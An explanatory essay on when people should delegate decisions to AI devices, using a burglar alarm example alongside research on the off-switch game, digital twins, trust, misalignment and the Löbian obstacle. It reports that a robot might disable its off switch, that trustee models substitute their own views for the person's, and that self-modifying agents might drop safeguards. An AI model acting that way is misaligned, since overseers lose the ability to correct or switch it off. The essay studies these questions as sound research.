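A larger b means more mistakes. With b at 100, the owner would allow about 38% of needless calls but would almost never cancel a justified one, and asking would still be worth about 30. These figures may underestimate the mistakes of an owner woken at three in the morning. If she cancels every call so that she can go back to sleep, she will also cancel the justified call with the highest stakes.

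They also derive a formula for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of asking is then

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow an act as its value rises. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with π′. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

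Their example of someone a machine should not ask is a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The car's uncertainty about what it should do is low, and the child's answer would provide almost no information about whether to stop. But the same calculation could lead a device to stop consulting a competent adult. An alarm that wrongly estimated its owner's error rate at 40% would call without asking her, although asking might be worth nearly 48. In the game, the owner's answer is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might do better to disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

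### How well language models predict one person

If a device could predict the owner's answer, it wouldn't have to wake her. To test whether language models can do this, researchers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer questions as one particular person would. They usually give the model many of that person's earlier answers, then compare its predictions with answers it wasn't given.

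*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises two early studies with encouraging results. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans using two-hour interviews. Since people don't always repeat their own answers two weeks later, they divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Twins with both interview and survey data scored 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with 0.74 for a model with only demographic facts. Accuracy was only 0.66 in economic games, which are closer to the decisions people might delegate. Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. Their accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 when divided by the participants' own consistency.

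A team that included Toubia then invited the same participants to 19 new studies. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 1,784 people with those of their twins on 164 measures, such as willingness to share a news article. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629.

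Kinzinger and Hartmann used a German household survey to build their own twins of 500 people, then tested the twins on 183 questions. Their figures in the table come from one model, Qwen 3, in a setting that allowed the same comparison. The correlations measure how well the twins reproduce the differences between people.

| What the model had | Accuracy, Peng and colleagues | Correlation, Peng and colleagues | Accuracy, Kinzinger and Hartmann | Correlation, Kinzinger and Hartmann |
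|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 | 0.706 | 0.27 |
| All the available answers | 0.748 | 0.20 | 0.762 | 0.50 |

In Peng and colleagues' study, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than those given 14 demographic facts, although the correlation improved. Suppose, for example, that two women of the same age and background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics may answer 3 for both, while full twins may answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each woman, but the full twins put the women in the right order. An alarm could likewise detect that its owner minds needless calls more than her neighbour does and still set the wrong threshold for each of them.

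The German twins did better, with accuracy of up to 0.788 and correlations of up to 0.59. But Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the survey that also supplied the personal data, so a twin could often draw on answers to closely related questions. Peng and colleagues used new studies, which more closely resemble the cases an owner hasn't foreseen. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still found performance modest at best.

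In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people the twins represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to general expectations and low average error did not prove that a model could predict an individual's answers. Peng and colleagues' twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so some owners could rely on such a device more than others.

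Tests with political choices have sometimes given better results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an experiment in which Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from a set of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted others better than a rule which assumed that everyone always prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side. The models had therefore learned something about the volunteers beyond their party loyalty.

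Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict the votes of 3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 Americans in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models were right about individuals around 85% of the time, helped by profiles that stated each voter's ideology. Yet their estimate of a demographic group's vote could be wrong by ten points or more. Mistakes that go both ways nearly cancel out, but if a model's only mistake is to wrongly predict that 15 voters in 100 will vote Democratic, its estimate is off by 15 points. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't help, because the model repeated its mistakes. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% in one model and 22% in the other, without lowering accuracy.

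What people say they will do can also mislead a model. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a game with AI agents and could announce whether they would cooperate or defect before deciding. Eight language models predicted the decisions. When the models were given the conversation, they predicted better on rounds where players kept their word and worse on rounds where players broke it, so their accuracy on announced decisions hardly changed. In Gabriel's terms, the models relied on expressed intentions when the players' behaviour revealed something else.

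### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Even if the alarm correctly predicts what the owner would have chosen and makes that choice, the choice may not reflect her values.

An accuracy score weights every mistake equally, or by its distance on a scale, which may not match how much each mistake matters to the owner. After a trigger, an owner who could see the hall would decide against a call 95.5% of the time. A device that always predicts "no call" would be right 95.5% of the time and would never report a burglar. A device that always calls would match her choice only 4.5% of the time, but it would serve her values better, and be worth 42 more to her per trigger, because it would report the rare burglary.

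A device can also match her choice by coincidence. If it would have chosen the same thing for anybody, her values did not influence the choice. In Peng and colleagues' study, the model without personal data often came close to people's answers in this way.

Even a device that has learned its owner's habits may serve her badly if it always chooses what she is most likely to choose. If she orders curry on 60% of Fridays and pizza on the rest, a device that always orders curry will match her choice 60% of the time, compared with 52% for one that varies its orders in the same proportions as she does, but it will never order pizza. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which included a study of choices by 1,000 Facebook users, found that AI agents choosing for people moved them towards more conventional options and narrowed their range. It warns that personal agents may narrow the range further by repeatedly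 selecting the most likely option.

Her likely choice may also be a mistake. If she would cancel a call because she wrongly believed that her brother was in the house, a perfect prediction would reproduce her error. A device could instead estimate what is good for her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares these two approaches using a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the people it represents would, while a trustee uses its own judgment about their interests.

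Researchers gave four language models profiles of invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how much each outcome would benefit the person in the short and long term, and voted for the better one. When trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes on disputed policies moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that position rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

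On matters where experts largely agree, such as reducing carbon emissions, the trustees moved towards the experts, which Fulay and colleagues count as a possible benefit. But the models' own positions already matched the experts', so a drift towards the models' own views could explain both results. The experiment also used invented voters, so it can't show whether a trustee's vote would have been better for anyone. It does show that when a model estimates what is good for a person, its own default views can replace hers.

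Counting correct predictions is a weaker test of a device than changing what its owner cares about and checking whether its choice changes too. If new police fees mean the owner no longer wants her alarm to call the police after the same trigger, but it still does, its earlier choices matched her wishes partly by luck.

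## Trusting a device whose decisions cannot be predicted

Changing what the owner wants and watching whether the alarm's decisions change is a good test, but she can use it only if she knows what the alarm should decide in each case. A device is most useful when she doesn't know, because it can detect or work out something she can't. The engineers who built AlphaGo could not predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could have played as well as it did. They had to approve the program without knowing what it would decide, much as an owner does when she leaves a device in charge of her house for a fortnight.

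### A biased device with better information

Suppose the owner stops relying on her brother to water the plants and buys a machine with a moisture sensor. The right amount of water depends on the weather while she is away, and averages 20 litres a day with variance σ². Her loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and the amount the plants get, so an error of 4 litres is four times as bad as an error of 2.

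If she fixes the amount before she leaves, she does best to choose the average, and her expected loss is σ². The machine measures the right amount exactly. But its maker hears more complaints about dead plants than about water bills, so the machine always adds b litres. Its loss is b² every day, and the owner should use it if

b² < σ²

With σ = 3 and b = 2, the machine's loss is 4 and hers would be 9. She should let the machine decide, even though it gives the plants the wrong amount every day. If b were 3, she would do equally well either way.

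Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Economists have studied it in firms, where a subordinate often knows more than the manager but wants something slightly different. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a manager may do better to hand over a decision than to ask for advice, because a subordinate who only gives advice has a reason to slant it. This holds as long as their aims differ little compared with the manager's uncertainty.

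Bengt Holmström had earlier analysed a compromise in which the manager lets the subordinate choose within a set range. Suppose every amount between 14.8 and 25.2 litres is equally likely to be the right one, which again makes σ about 3. The owner then does best to cap the machine at 23.2 litres. This lowers the average loss from 4 to about 3, and she can set the limit without knowing any particular day's weather.

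If she knew that the machine always added 2 litres, and could change its program, she would make it subtract 2 and lose nothing. A bias does lasting harm only if she doesn't know its size or can't correct it. When she is unsure of b, she should compare σ² with the average of b². If the machine is equally likely to add nothing or 5 litres, the average of b² is 12.5, which is more than σ² = 9, so she should set the amount herself. She could tolerate the average bias of 2.5 litres if it were certain.

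The classic economic models assume that the manager knows the subordinate's bias. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider this unrealistic for AI systems. They analyse an owner who is uncertain about a device's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), alignment (how close its values are to hers) and reach (the range of acts and problems open to it). They ask when she should leave every possible decision to the device, which they call universal delegation, and when she should leave it only decisions of a particular kind.

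### Total trust

Suppose for now that the device has exactly the owner's values, so only its beliefs can let her down. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what she must think of those beliefs if she would rather let the device make any decision at all. Let X be any quantity she is unsure about, and t any number. She totally trusts the device if, for every X and every t,

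E_owner[X | E_device(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

In words, if she learned only that the device's estimate of X was at least t, her own estimate of X would be at least t too. X might be the value of calling the police tonight. Or it might equal 1 if there is a burglar and 0 if there isn't, in which case the estimate of X is the probability of a burglar. Dorst and colleagues prove that she totally trusts the device if and only if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting it choose as by choosing any option herself.

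One of their examples, adapted to the alarm, clearly fails this condition. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance of a burglar and knows that somebody has wired the sensor backwards. The device gives a burglar a probability of 0.2 when there is one and 0.8 when there isn't. If she learned that the device's probability was at least 0.8, she would be certain that the hall was empty, so her own probability would be 0, far below 0.8. The device would lose every even-money bet it made for her, whereas she would expect to break even by picking a side herself.

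Another of their examples is much harder to spot. The numbers below are theirs, and the burglary is added for illustration. The second column gives the owner's probabilities, and the next three give the device's, which depend on what is really happening.

| What is happening | Owner's probability | Device: thief | Device: nobody | Device: brother | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief is in the hall | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | +29 |
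| Nobody is there | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | −3 |
| Her brother is there | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −13 |

The device's expected value for a call is 6.9 if there is a thief, 0.3 if there is nobody and 0.6 if the owner's brother is there, so it calls in all three cases. Calling every time is worth 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26 by the owner's own probabilities, so she would rather it never called.

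Yet she would find nothing wrong if she checked the device one question at a time. For example, it gives a thief a probability of at least 0.30 only when the thief or her brother is there. If she learned that it had done so, her own probability of a thief would be 0.17 / 0.44, or about 0.39, which is also above 0.30. The device passes the same check on every other yes-or-no question about the three possibilities. The fault appears only when it combines all its probabilities to value a call. A maker that advertises how reliably its software answers "is this a burglar?" has therefore not shown that an owner should let it decide what to do.

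Total trust doesn't require the owner to adopt the device's probabilities. The LessWrong post *local trust* describes an adviser who is overconfident when she claims to be 75% sure. Whatever the payoffs, a person may still do better to let the adviser decide than to decide without her, even though he wouldn't adopt the 75% figure if he heard it.

An owner can also trust a device about one thing and not another. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whom one trusts about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. They prove that totally trusting someone's estimate of a single quantity amounts to expecting it to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. They count a wide range of measures as reasonable, including some that depend mostly on whether an estimate falls on the right side of a particular number. An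 alarm's owner needs to trust it in this way only about the things that affect the value of a call.

### Why a slight difference in values defeats universal delegation

Herrmann and colleagues next allow the device's values to differ from the owner's. They prove that if she would leave every decision to the device, she must agree with it very closely. If she learned the device's beliefs and values and then preferred one act to another, the device would have to share that preference.

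Suppose the owner's threshold for calling the police is 0.070 and the device's is 0.069. Both thresholds lead to the same decision for nearly every signal. But if a signal put the probability of a burglary at 0.0695, the device would call although she wouldn't want it to. With the earlier values of 2,000 for a justified call and −150 for a needless one, that call would leave her about 0.6 worse off on average.

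She might answer that the device knows so much more than she does that it will make up this small loss on other nights. That would be a good answer if she were judging all the nights together, but universal delegation requires her to prefer the device for each decision taken separately. Herrmann and colleagues' proof uses this requirement to construct a decision in which the device's extra knowledge is useless:

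- Take a night on which the device has certain beliefs and values, and suppose that, knowing them, the owner would prefer silence while the device prefers to call.
- Now imagine a choice between two plans. One is to stay silent on nights like this, and the other is to call on them. On all other nights, both plans do the same thing.
- The device chooses the plan to call. Nothing it knows about other nights can help, because the two plans don't differ there.
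- The owner expects more from the plan to stay silent, so she would rather make this decision herself.

A single decision like this is enough to rule out universal delegation. The construction works however close the two thresholds are, as long as a possible signal falls between them.

The proof requires that any two acts can be combined into a plan of this kind, that the device is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that it might choose either of two acts when it is indifferent between them. There must also be two outcomes that the owner ranks differently and that some act can guarantee. Both the owner and the device must maximise expected utility, though Herrmann and colleagues admit that AI systems built on neural networks rarely do. They argue that a device with less orderly reasoning can only be harder to approve.

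The theorem is less worrying for an alarm owner than it sounds, because nobody will ever offer her the artificial choice used in the proof. It also ignores how often she and the device would disagree and how much she would lose. A device that would lose her 0.6 once in a century fails in the same way as one that would burn the house down. The result is more relevant to a general-purpose AI agent, which might face almost any decision. Herrmann and colleagues think it helps explain why full automation may be unwise even if AI systems are very capable.

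### Delegating one kind of decision

If the owner delegates only some decisions, she can tolerate much more disagreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a bet wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't, and the owner must decide whether to delegate before she learns x. She gives rain a probability of 0.5. The device shares her values, but its forecasts are far too cautious. It gives rain a probability of 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and 0.4 whenever it isn't.

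If x is below 0.4, the device accepts the bet in either case, and so would she. If x is above 0.6, both would refuse. If x is in between, the device accepts exactly when it is going to rain, which is better than she could do alone. She therefore never does worse by delegating than by deciding for herself. But suppose x is 0.9 and she learns that the device's probability is 0.6. She would then know that it was going to rain and would want to accept, but the device would refuse. This disagreement would rule out universal delegation if the device could also face plans like those in the proof. It does no harm when the device decides only whether to accept a simple bet on rain, because she would have refused a bet at that price on her own.

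Better information can also make up for a large difference in values. In an earlier example, the maker had set the alarm's threshold at 0.007, although the owner's was 0.070, and she lost an average of 1.10 a night compared with never calling. Suppose a better camera reduces false triggers from 2% to 0.5% of nights without a burglary. The alarm still calls after every trigger, but she gains 1.90 a night from justified calls and loses 0.75 from needless ones, for a net gain of 1.15. The maker's values are still as far from hers, but they do less harm because a trigger now means a burglary with probability 0.16, which is above both thresholds.

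A device can be worth delegating to because it has options its owner lacks, even if their beliefs and values are identical. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice may come across any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, which she can open or leave shut. She opens the first two and leaves the third shut, so if all three are equally likely, she makes about 0.67 per box she comes across. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but may also come across two boxes worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If all five are equally likely, he makes 1.9 per box. Alice would gain by letting him act for her even if he kept 1 per box as a fee. She would gain even if he wanted to harm her, provided that his worst option was better for her than her best.

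Allowing a device to take more kinds of action can also make things worse. An alarm that can lock doors could lock a firefighter out, which was not possible when the alarm could only telephone.

Herrmann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how well the device would do on the problems it would meet with how well the owner would do on those she would meet. This comparison is sensible, but their score for it is flawed. The score adds up the losses from mistakes and subtracts the gains from correct choices, so lower is better. It counts the device's refusal of a gamble as a mistake if the gamble would have won, even if refusing was wise.

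When the owner and the device face the same problems, Herrmann and colleagues compare only the losses, which ranks the two correctly. When the problems differ, they use the full score, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose the owner would face only a gamble sure to pay 1, which gives her a score of −1, where lower is better. Half the time, the device would face a gamble sure to pay 3. The other half, it would face one that pays 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 5, which it would rightly refuse. The device would earn 1.5 on average, but its score would be −0.5 because the score counts the missed chance of 20 against it. By this score she should keep the decision, although she would earn more by delegating. Comparing average earnings would avoid the problem.

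The owner may not know enough about the device to make either comparison. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn by trying it repeatedly and recording the results, which led to the right choice in their preliminary simulations. They add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It is also slow when the important event is rare. If the alarm triggers falsely on 2% of nights, its owner will see about seven needless calls in the first year. At one burglary per 1,000 nights, she would have to wait about ten years to see how it handled three or four.

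### A successor that acts on proofs

Some researchers have looked for a guarantee instead of an average. They usually discuss an AI system that builds another one, but the builder could also be a person. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the general problem robust delegation. A builder wants a more intelligent successor to pursue her goals. She has all the power in the sense that she decides what to build, but the successor is so much more intelligent than she is that, in another sense, it has the power.

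Part of this problem is Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which is reasoning about agents much smarter than oneself and deciding whether to trust them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 requirement that a theory of trust allow for a builder who can't predict what the successor will do and must rely on general properties of its design.

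The successor may build its own successor, so whatever made it trustworthy needs to survive each step. Researchers say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so it repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. Imagine a builder who will switch on a successor only if she can prove that all its acts will be safe. The successor likewise acts only when it has found a proof, from its own axioms, that the act is safe. This seems like an ideal arrangement, but it leads to a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. *The Löbian obstacle and why you should care* sets out the reasoning in symbols, and in words it goes roughly as follows:

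1. By inspecting the design, the builder proves that if the successor performs an act, then its axioms prove that the act is safe.
2. She needs to prove something different, namely that if the successor performs an act, then the act is safe.
3. To get from one to the other, she must prove that if the successor's axioms prove an act safe, then it really is safe. She must do this for every act the successor might perform.
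4. If the successor has the same axioms as she does, she must therefore prove that her own axioms never wrongly prove an act safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, she can prove this about a particular act only if she can already prove that the act is safe.

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. If □P means that P is provable, the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be "opening the door is safe", and suppose the builder's axioms prove that if P is provable, then P is true. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". Logicians can construct such a sentence in any system that includes basic arithmetic.

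Suppose S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S, it can prove P. By the builder's assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true, which is S itself. The builder can carry out this argument within her own system, so she has proved S. S is therefore provable, and she can conclude P, that opening the door is safe, without having used any information about the door.

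The same argument works for any act. If the builder could prove the statement in step 3 for every act, she could prove every act safe, including setting fire to the house, and her axioms would be useless as a test of safety. She therefore can't approve the successor by this route, even though it might never do anything wrong.

The builder can still approve the successor's actions one at a time. If the successor shows her its proof that opening the door is safe, she can check each line and accept the conclusion, because the proof uses only her own axioms. She needs the statement in step 3 only to approve proofs she hasn't seen. But if she has to check every proof, she can't let the successor act unsupervised.

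### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the successor weaker axioms than its builder's. According to the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, the original result is that an agent can prove another agent's conclusions trustworthy only if the other agent reasons in a strictly weaker system. A successor with weaker axioms but a much faster computer might still be more useful than its builder. But its own successor would need even weaker axioms, and after enough generations the axioms might be too weak for the work.

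A mathematician normally believes a theorem that a colleague has proved, without first proving that mathematics contains no contradictions. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent could similarly believe that its formal logic is sound, while holding that belief outside the logic. The agent would then accept a proof from any source that used the same logic, including a successor with more computing power. One reader replied that adding this belief to the old logic only creates a new system, which can trust agents that use the old logic but still can't prove that its own conclusions are true.

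The reply is right if the agent must prove everything it relies on. But an agent could trust its own reasoning without proof, as people do. Its trust in the successor would then depend partly on a belief that might be false, so the builder would lose the guarantee she wanted from proofs.

James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, takes up an older idea but weakens its requirement. His program tries to prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly. In the steps above, the builder would stop at step 1, where she knows that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does, and accept that as good enough. But a proof guarantees safety only if the axioms are sound, which she still hasn't proved. Payor expects the method to be brittle, though he thinks it may form part of a more general answer.

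Demski and colleagues consider agents that maximise expected utility instead of relying on proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. An agent can give a 99% probability to its successor's conclusions being true without having proved any of them. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors, and *Understanding Trust* sketches theorems that would show this.

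Under one definition, an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on which modifications are available. For example, an owner whose alarm has three sensitivity settings may be content with the middle one but still want a setting between the middle and the highest.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation, even if another act looks better now. The alarm's owner similarly chooses a policy before any signal arrives. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewriting itself. They assume that an agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour,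 not on how it reached its decisions. Any policy that includes rewriting is then only as good as one in which the agent behaves from the start as the rewritten agent would, because both produce the same behaviour.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. An agent that has already chosen its response to every possible observation has no later decisions left to make, so it never has to trust one. Even a powerful agent also could not realistically plan everything in one enormous calculation, and Savage had said much the same about people.

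In another version of the theory, the agent chooses each act separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. This is closer to the owner's situation with her device, but it creates a new problem. Suppose someone offers an agent a red button and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it pressed green the other time with probability q, the expected payoff in dollars is 10q for green and 5(1 − q) for red. It will therefore press red whenever q is less than one third, and may get $5 by pressing red twice when it could have had $10.

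An agent that knew it was prone to this would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that the agent trusts its other decisions, Demski and colleagues have to assume that no such problem arises. They describe this as the agent making a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then try to replace it with narrower assumptions. One is, roughly, that the agent expects its later decision to be the one that best fits what it does now.

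A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if that expectation is slightly wrong. If it is wrong by at most ε, the agent may prefer to rewrite itself, but the strength of that preference is also at most ε. To trust itself fully in the long run, the agent would have to learn to predict its own later decisions so well that ε shrank to zero, and the follow-up doesn't claim that this will always happen.

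None of this work is ready for use. Demski and colleagues call their theorems preliminary and write that such results are still far from offering much practical advice.

### Which devices the obstacle concerns

A motion alarm doesn't raise the Löbian obstacle, because it doesn't prove anything from axioms. Its maker can list everything it might do and check the list. An alarm with a large face-recognition model is harder to approve, since nobody can list its responses to every possible picture. But it doesn't act on proofs, so it doesn't raise the obstacle either. Its owner needs to know how accurate it is, whose threshold it uses and what it can do besides make a phone call, and she can find out from test results and arithmetic.

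The obstacle matters for a device that reasons as its builder does and must judge other reasoners, including later versions of itself. For example, an AI agent that can replace its own software might install a new version only if it can prove that version safe. Such an agent might reject a good successor. With a looser test, it might accept a successor that lacks some of its own safeguards, and the owner's approval of the original version would then give little reason to trust the new one. The builder can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting the device change itself, but this also rules out any improvements the device might have made.

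Demski and colleagues apply their definition of trust both to people trusting AI systems and to AI systems trusting people. People can justifiably trust an AI system if they would have no cause to wish they had built it differently. An AI system trusts a person if it doesn't want to interfere with her decisions, even when she is about to change its program or switch it off. An owner who can't predict her device's decisions has good reason to want it to trust her in this way, since she may not know that she disagrees with a decision until she sees it.

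## When the owner would decide otherwise at the time

An owner can set her alarm herself and find a month later that it has made a decision she would have refused to make, even if the device is not faulty. Choosing a policy in advance gives the same result as deciding at the time only if nobody changes their behavior in response to the policy, her values stay the same, and she learns nothing beyond the signal the device receives. Whether an unwelcome decision still reflects her values depends on which of these conditions has failed.

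One way to tell whether the device's decision reflects its owner's values is to ask whether she would still have chosen the setting if someone had described the situation to her when she chose it.

### An alarm that deters burglars

The owner in the earlier example loses 150 from a needless call and gains 2,000 from a justified one. Her sensor triggers on 95% of nights with a burglary and 2% of nights without one. Calling after a trigger lost her 1.10 a night on average, so it seemed that she should never let the alarm call.

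That calculation left out the burglars who see the alarm and go elsewhere. Suppose a visible alarm reduces burglaries from 1 night in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and each burglary costs her 10,000.

| Effect of an alarm that calls | Value per night |
|---|---|
| Burglaries prevented: (0.001 − 0.0002) × 10,000 | +8.00 |
| Justified calls: 0.0002 × 0.95 × 2,000 | +0.38 |
| Needless calls: 0.9998 × 0.02 × 150 | −3.00 |
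| Total, compared with no alarm | +5.38 |

The policy of calling gains her about 5.4 a night, even though each call loses her about 130 on average. When the sensor triggers, the probability of a burglary is now only about 0.009, far below her threshold of 0.070. Before the alarm deterred anyone, a call would have lost her about 52. The loss grows as the alarm deters more burglars, because a larger share of its calls are then false.

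She would gain even with much less deterrence than this. If the chance of a burglary each night is q once the alarm is up, her gain is 7 − 8,097q, which is positive as long as burglaries fall by at least 14%.

But if burglars react only to the box on the wall, she would do even better to keep the box and disconnect the telephone, which would gain her the full 8. The calls are worth making only if burglars can tell whether the telephone is connected, perhaps because they hear that the police never come. On these figures, she should keep it connected if burglaries would rise above about 1 night in 2,200 with a dummy box.

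The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who makes a threat commits to something she would rather not do when the time comes. Other people have little reason to believe her unless they know she can no longer back down. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth after a nuclear attack. It deters nobody, because an American bomber is on its way before the Soviet leader has announced that the machine exists.

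Schelling also pointed out that this is why people sometimes delegate to someone with different motives, as when extortionists employ sadists to collect their money. An alarm with the wrong values can be useful to its owner in the same way. The maker's threshold of about 0.007 was much too low for her when nobody reacted to the alarm. With a visible alarm, however, a device that applied her own threshold of 0.070 to each trigger would never call, and burglars might eventually learn this. She would be better off with a device that used the maker's threshold, which would call every time.

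### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Suppose the sensor triggers, the owner wakes up, and a screen gives her ten seconds to cancel the call. The alarm has already deterred anyone it was going to deter tonight. Letting the call go through would lose her 130 on average and deter no one else tonight, so she seems to have good reason to cancel it.

If other burglars would hear that she had cancelled the call, she has an ordinary reason to let it go ahead, because cancelling would weaken deterrence somewhat in future. The difficulty remains only if nobody would ever find out.

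The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a more dangerous break-in in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe, and the police are fifteen minutes away. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Parfit thought taking the drug was rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational. On this view, the owner was right to install the alarm and would also be right to cancel the call if she could. If the device has no cancel button, the call goes through without her having to act irrationally.

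David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention, knowing what it may require, it is rational to carry it out. His main example was nuclear retaliation, where this is very hard to accept because the retaliation would kill millions after it had lost its purpose. He narrowed the claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which holds that a person should follow a plan through only if she does better by following it than she would have without it. A failed nuclear threat doesn't meet this condition.

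The alarm is a more favourable case, because its owner makes a small threat every night. A needless call costs her 150, but a year of the policy gains her nearly 2,000. Under Gauthier's later condition, she should let the alarm call if she applies the condition to the whole year, but cancel if she applies it to tonight alone. He had whole plans in mind, which favours the year, though an owner who is moving house tomorrow might reasonably ask why the past year should matter.

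Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), compared three kinds of chooser. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and drops it when something else looks better. A sophisticated chooser predicts which plans she would drop and doesn't rely on them. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. Suppose each had to telephone the police herself, and burglars could tell which kind of chooser she was. The sophisticated owner would know she was going to cancel, so she would pay up to 5.4 a night for a device that made the calls for her. The resolute owner would get the same benefit without paying. McClennen took such savings as an argument that resolute choice is rational. His critics reply that they show only that resolution is a useful trait, which Parfit could also say of the drug.

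Updateless decision theory leads to the same act as resolute choice here, because it also judges an act from before the agent knew its situation, but it applies even where nobody made a plan. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the exchange about the alarm, published a well-known example in 2009. A being that reliably predicts what people will do tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails. The obvious objection is that the agent gives away $100 for a result it knows didn't happen. The method also depends heavily on the agent's initial probabilities, because the agent judges every later choice by them.

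We can say whose values the alarm's call reflects without settling this dispute about whether cancelling would be rational. The call reflects the owner's values, even though she would stop it if she could. The 150, the 2,000 and the 10,000 are her figures, and they are the same at three in the morning as they were in the shop. She would still have bought the alarm if the salesman had described the whole situation to her, including the wish to cancel.

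### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. His order also produced a result he would reject at the time, but in this case because what he wanted had changed.

The economist Robert Strotz explained in the 1950s how this can happen without an outside influence like the Sirens' song. Suppose a woman gives everything in the future half the weight she gives to the present. Watching videos for an extra hour at eleven tonight would bring her a benefit of 6 then and a harm of 10 tomorrow, when she is tired. At breakfast, both are in the future, so she weighs a benefit of 3 against a harm of 5 and decides to go to bed on time. At eleven, the benefit is immediate and counts in full, so she weighs 6 against 5 and keeps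 watching. Strotz showed that a person can be sure of keeping to her plans only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, so that the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they approach. Otherwise, she can choose a plan she will follow, or she can bind herself, for instance with a router that cuts off the internet at eleven.

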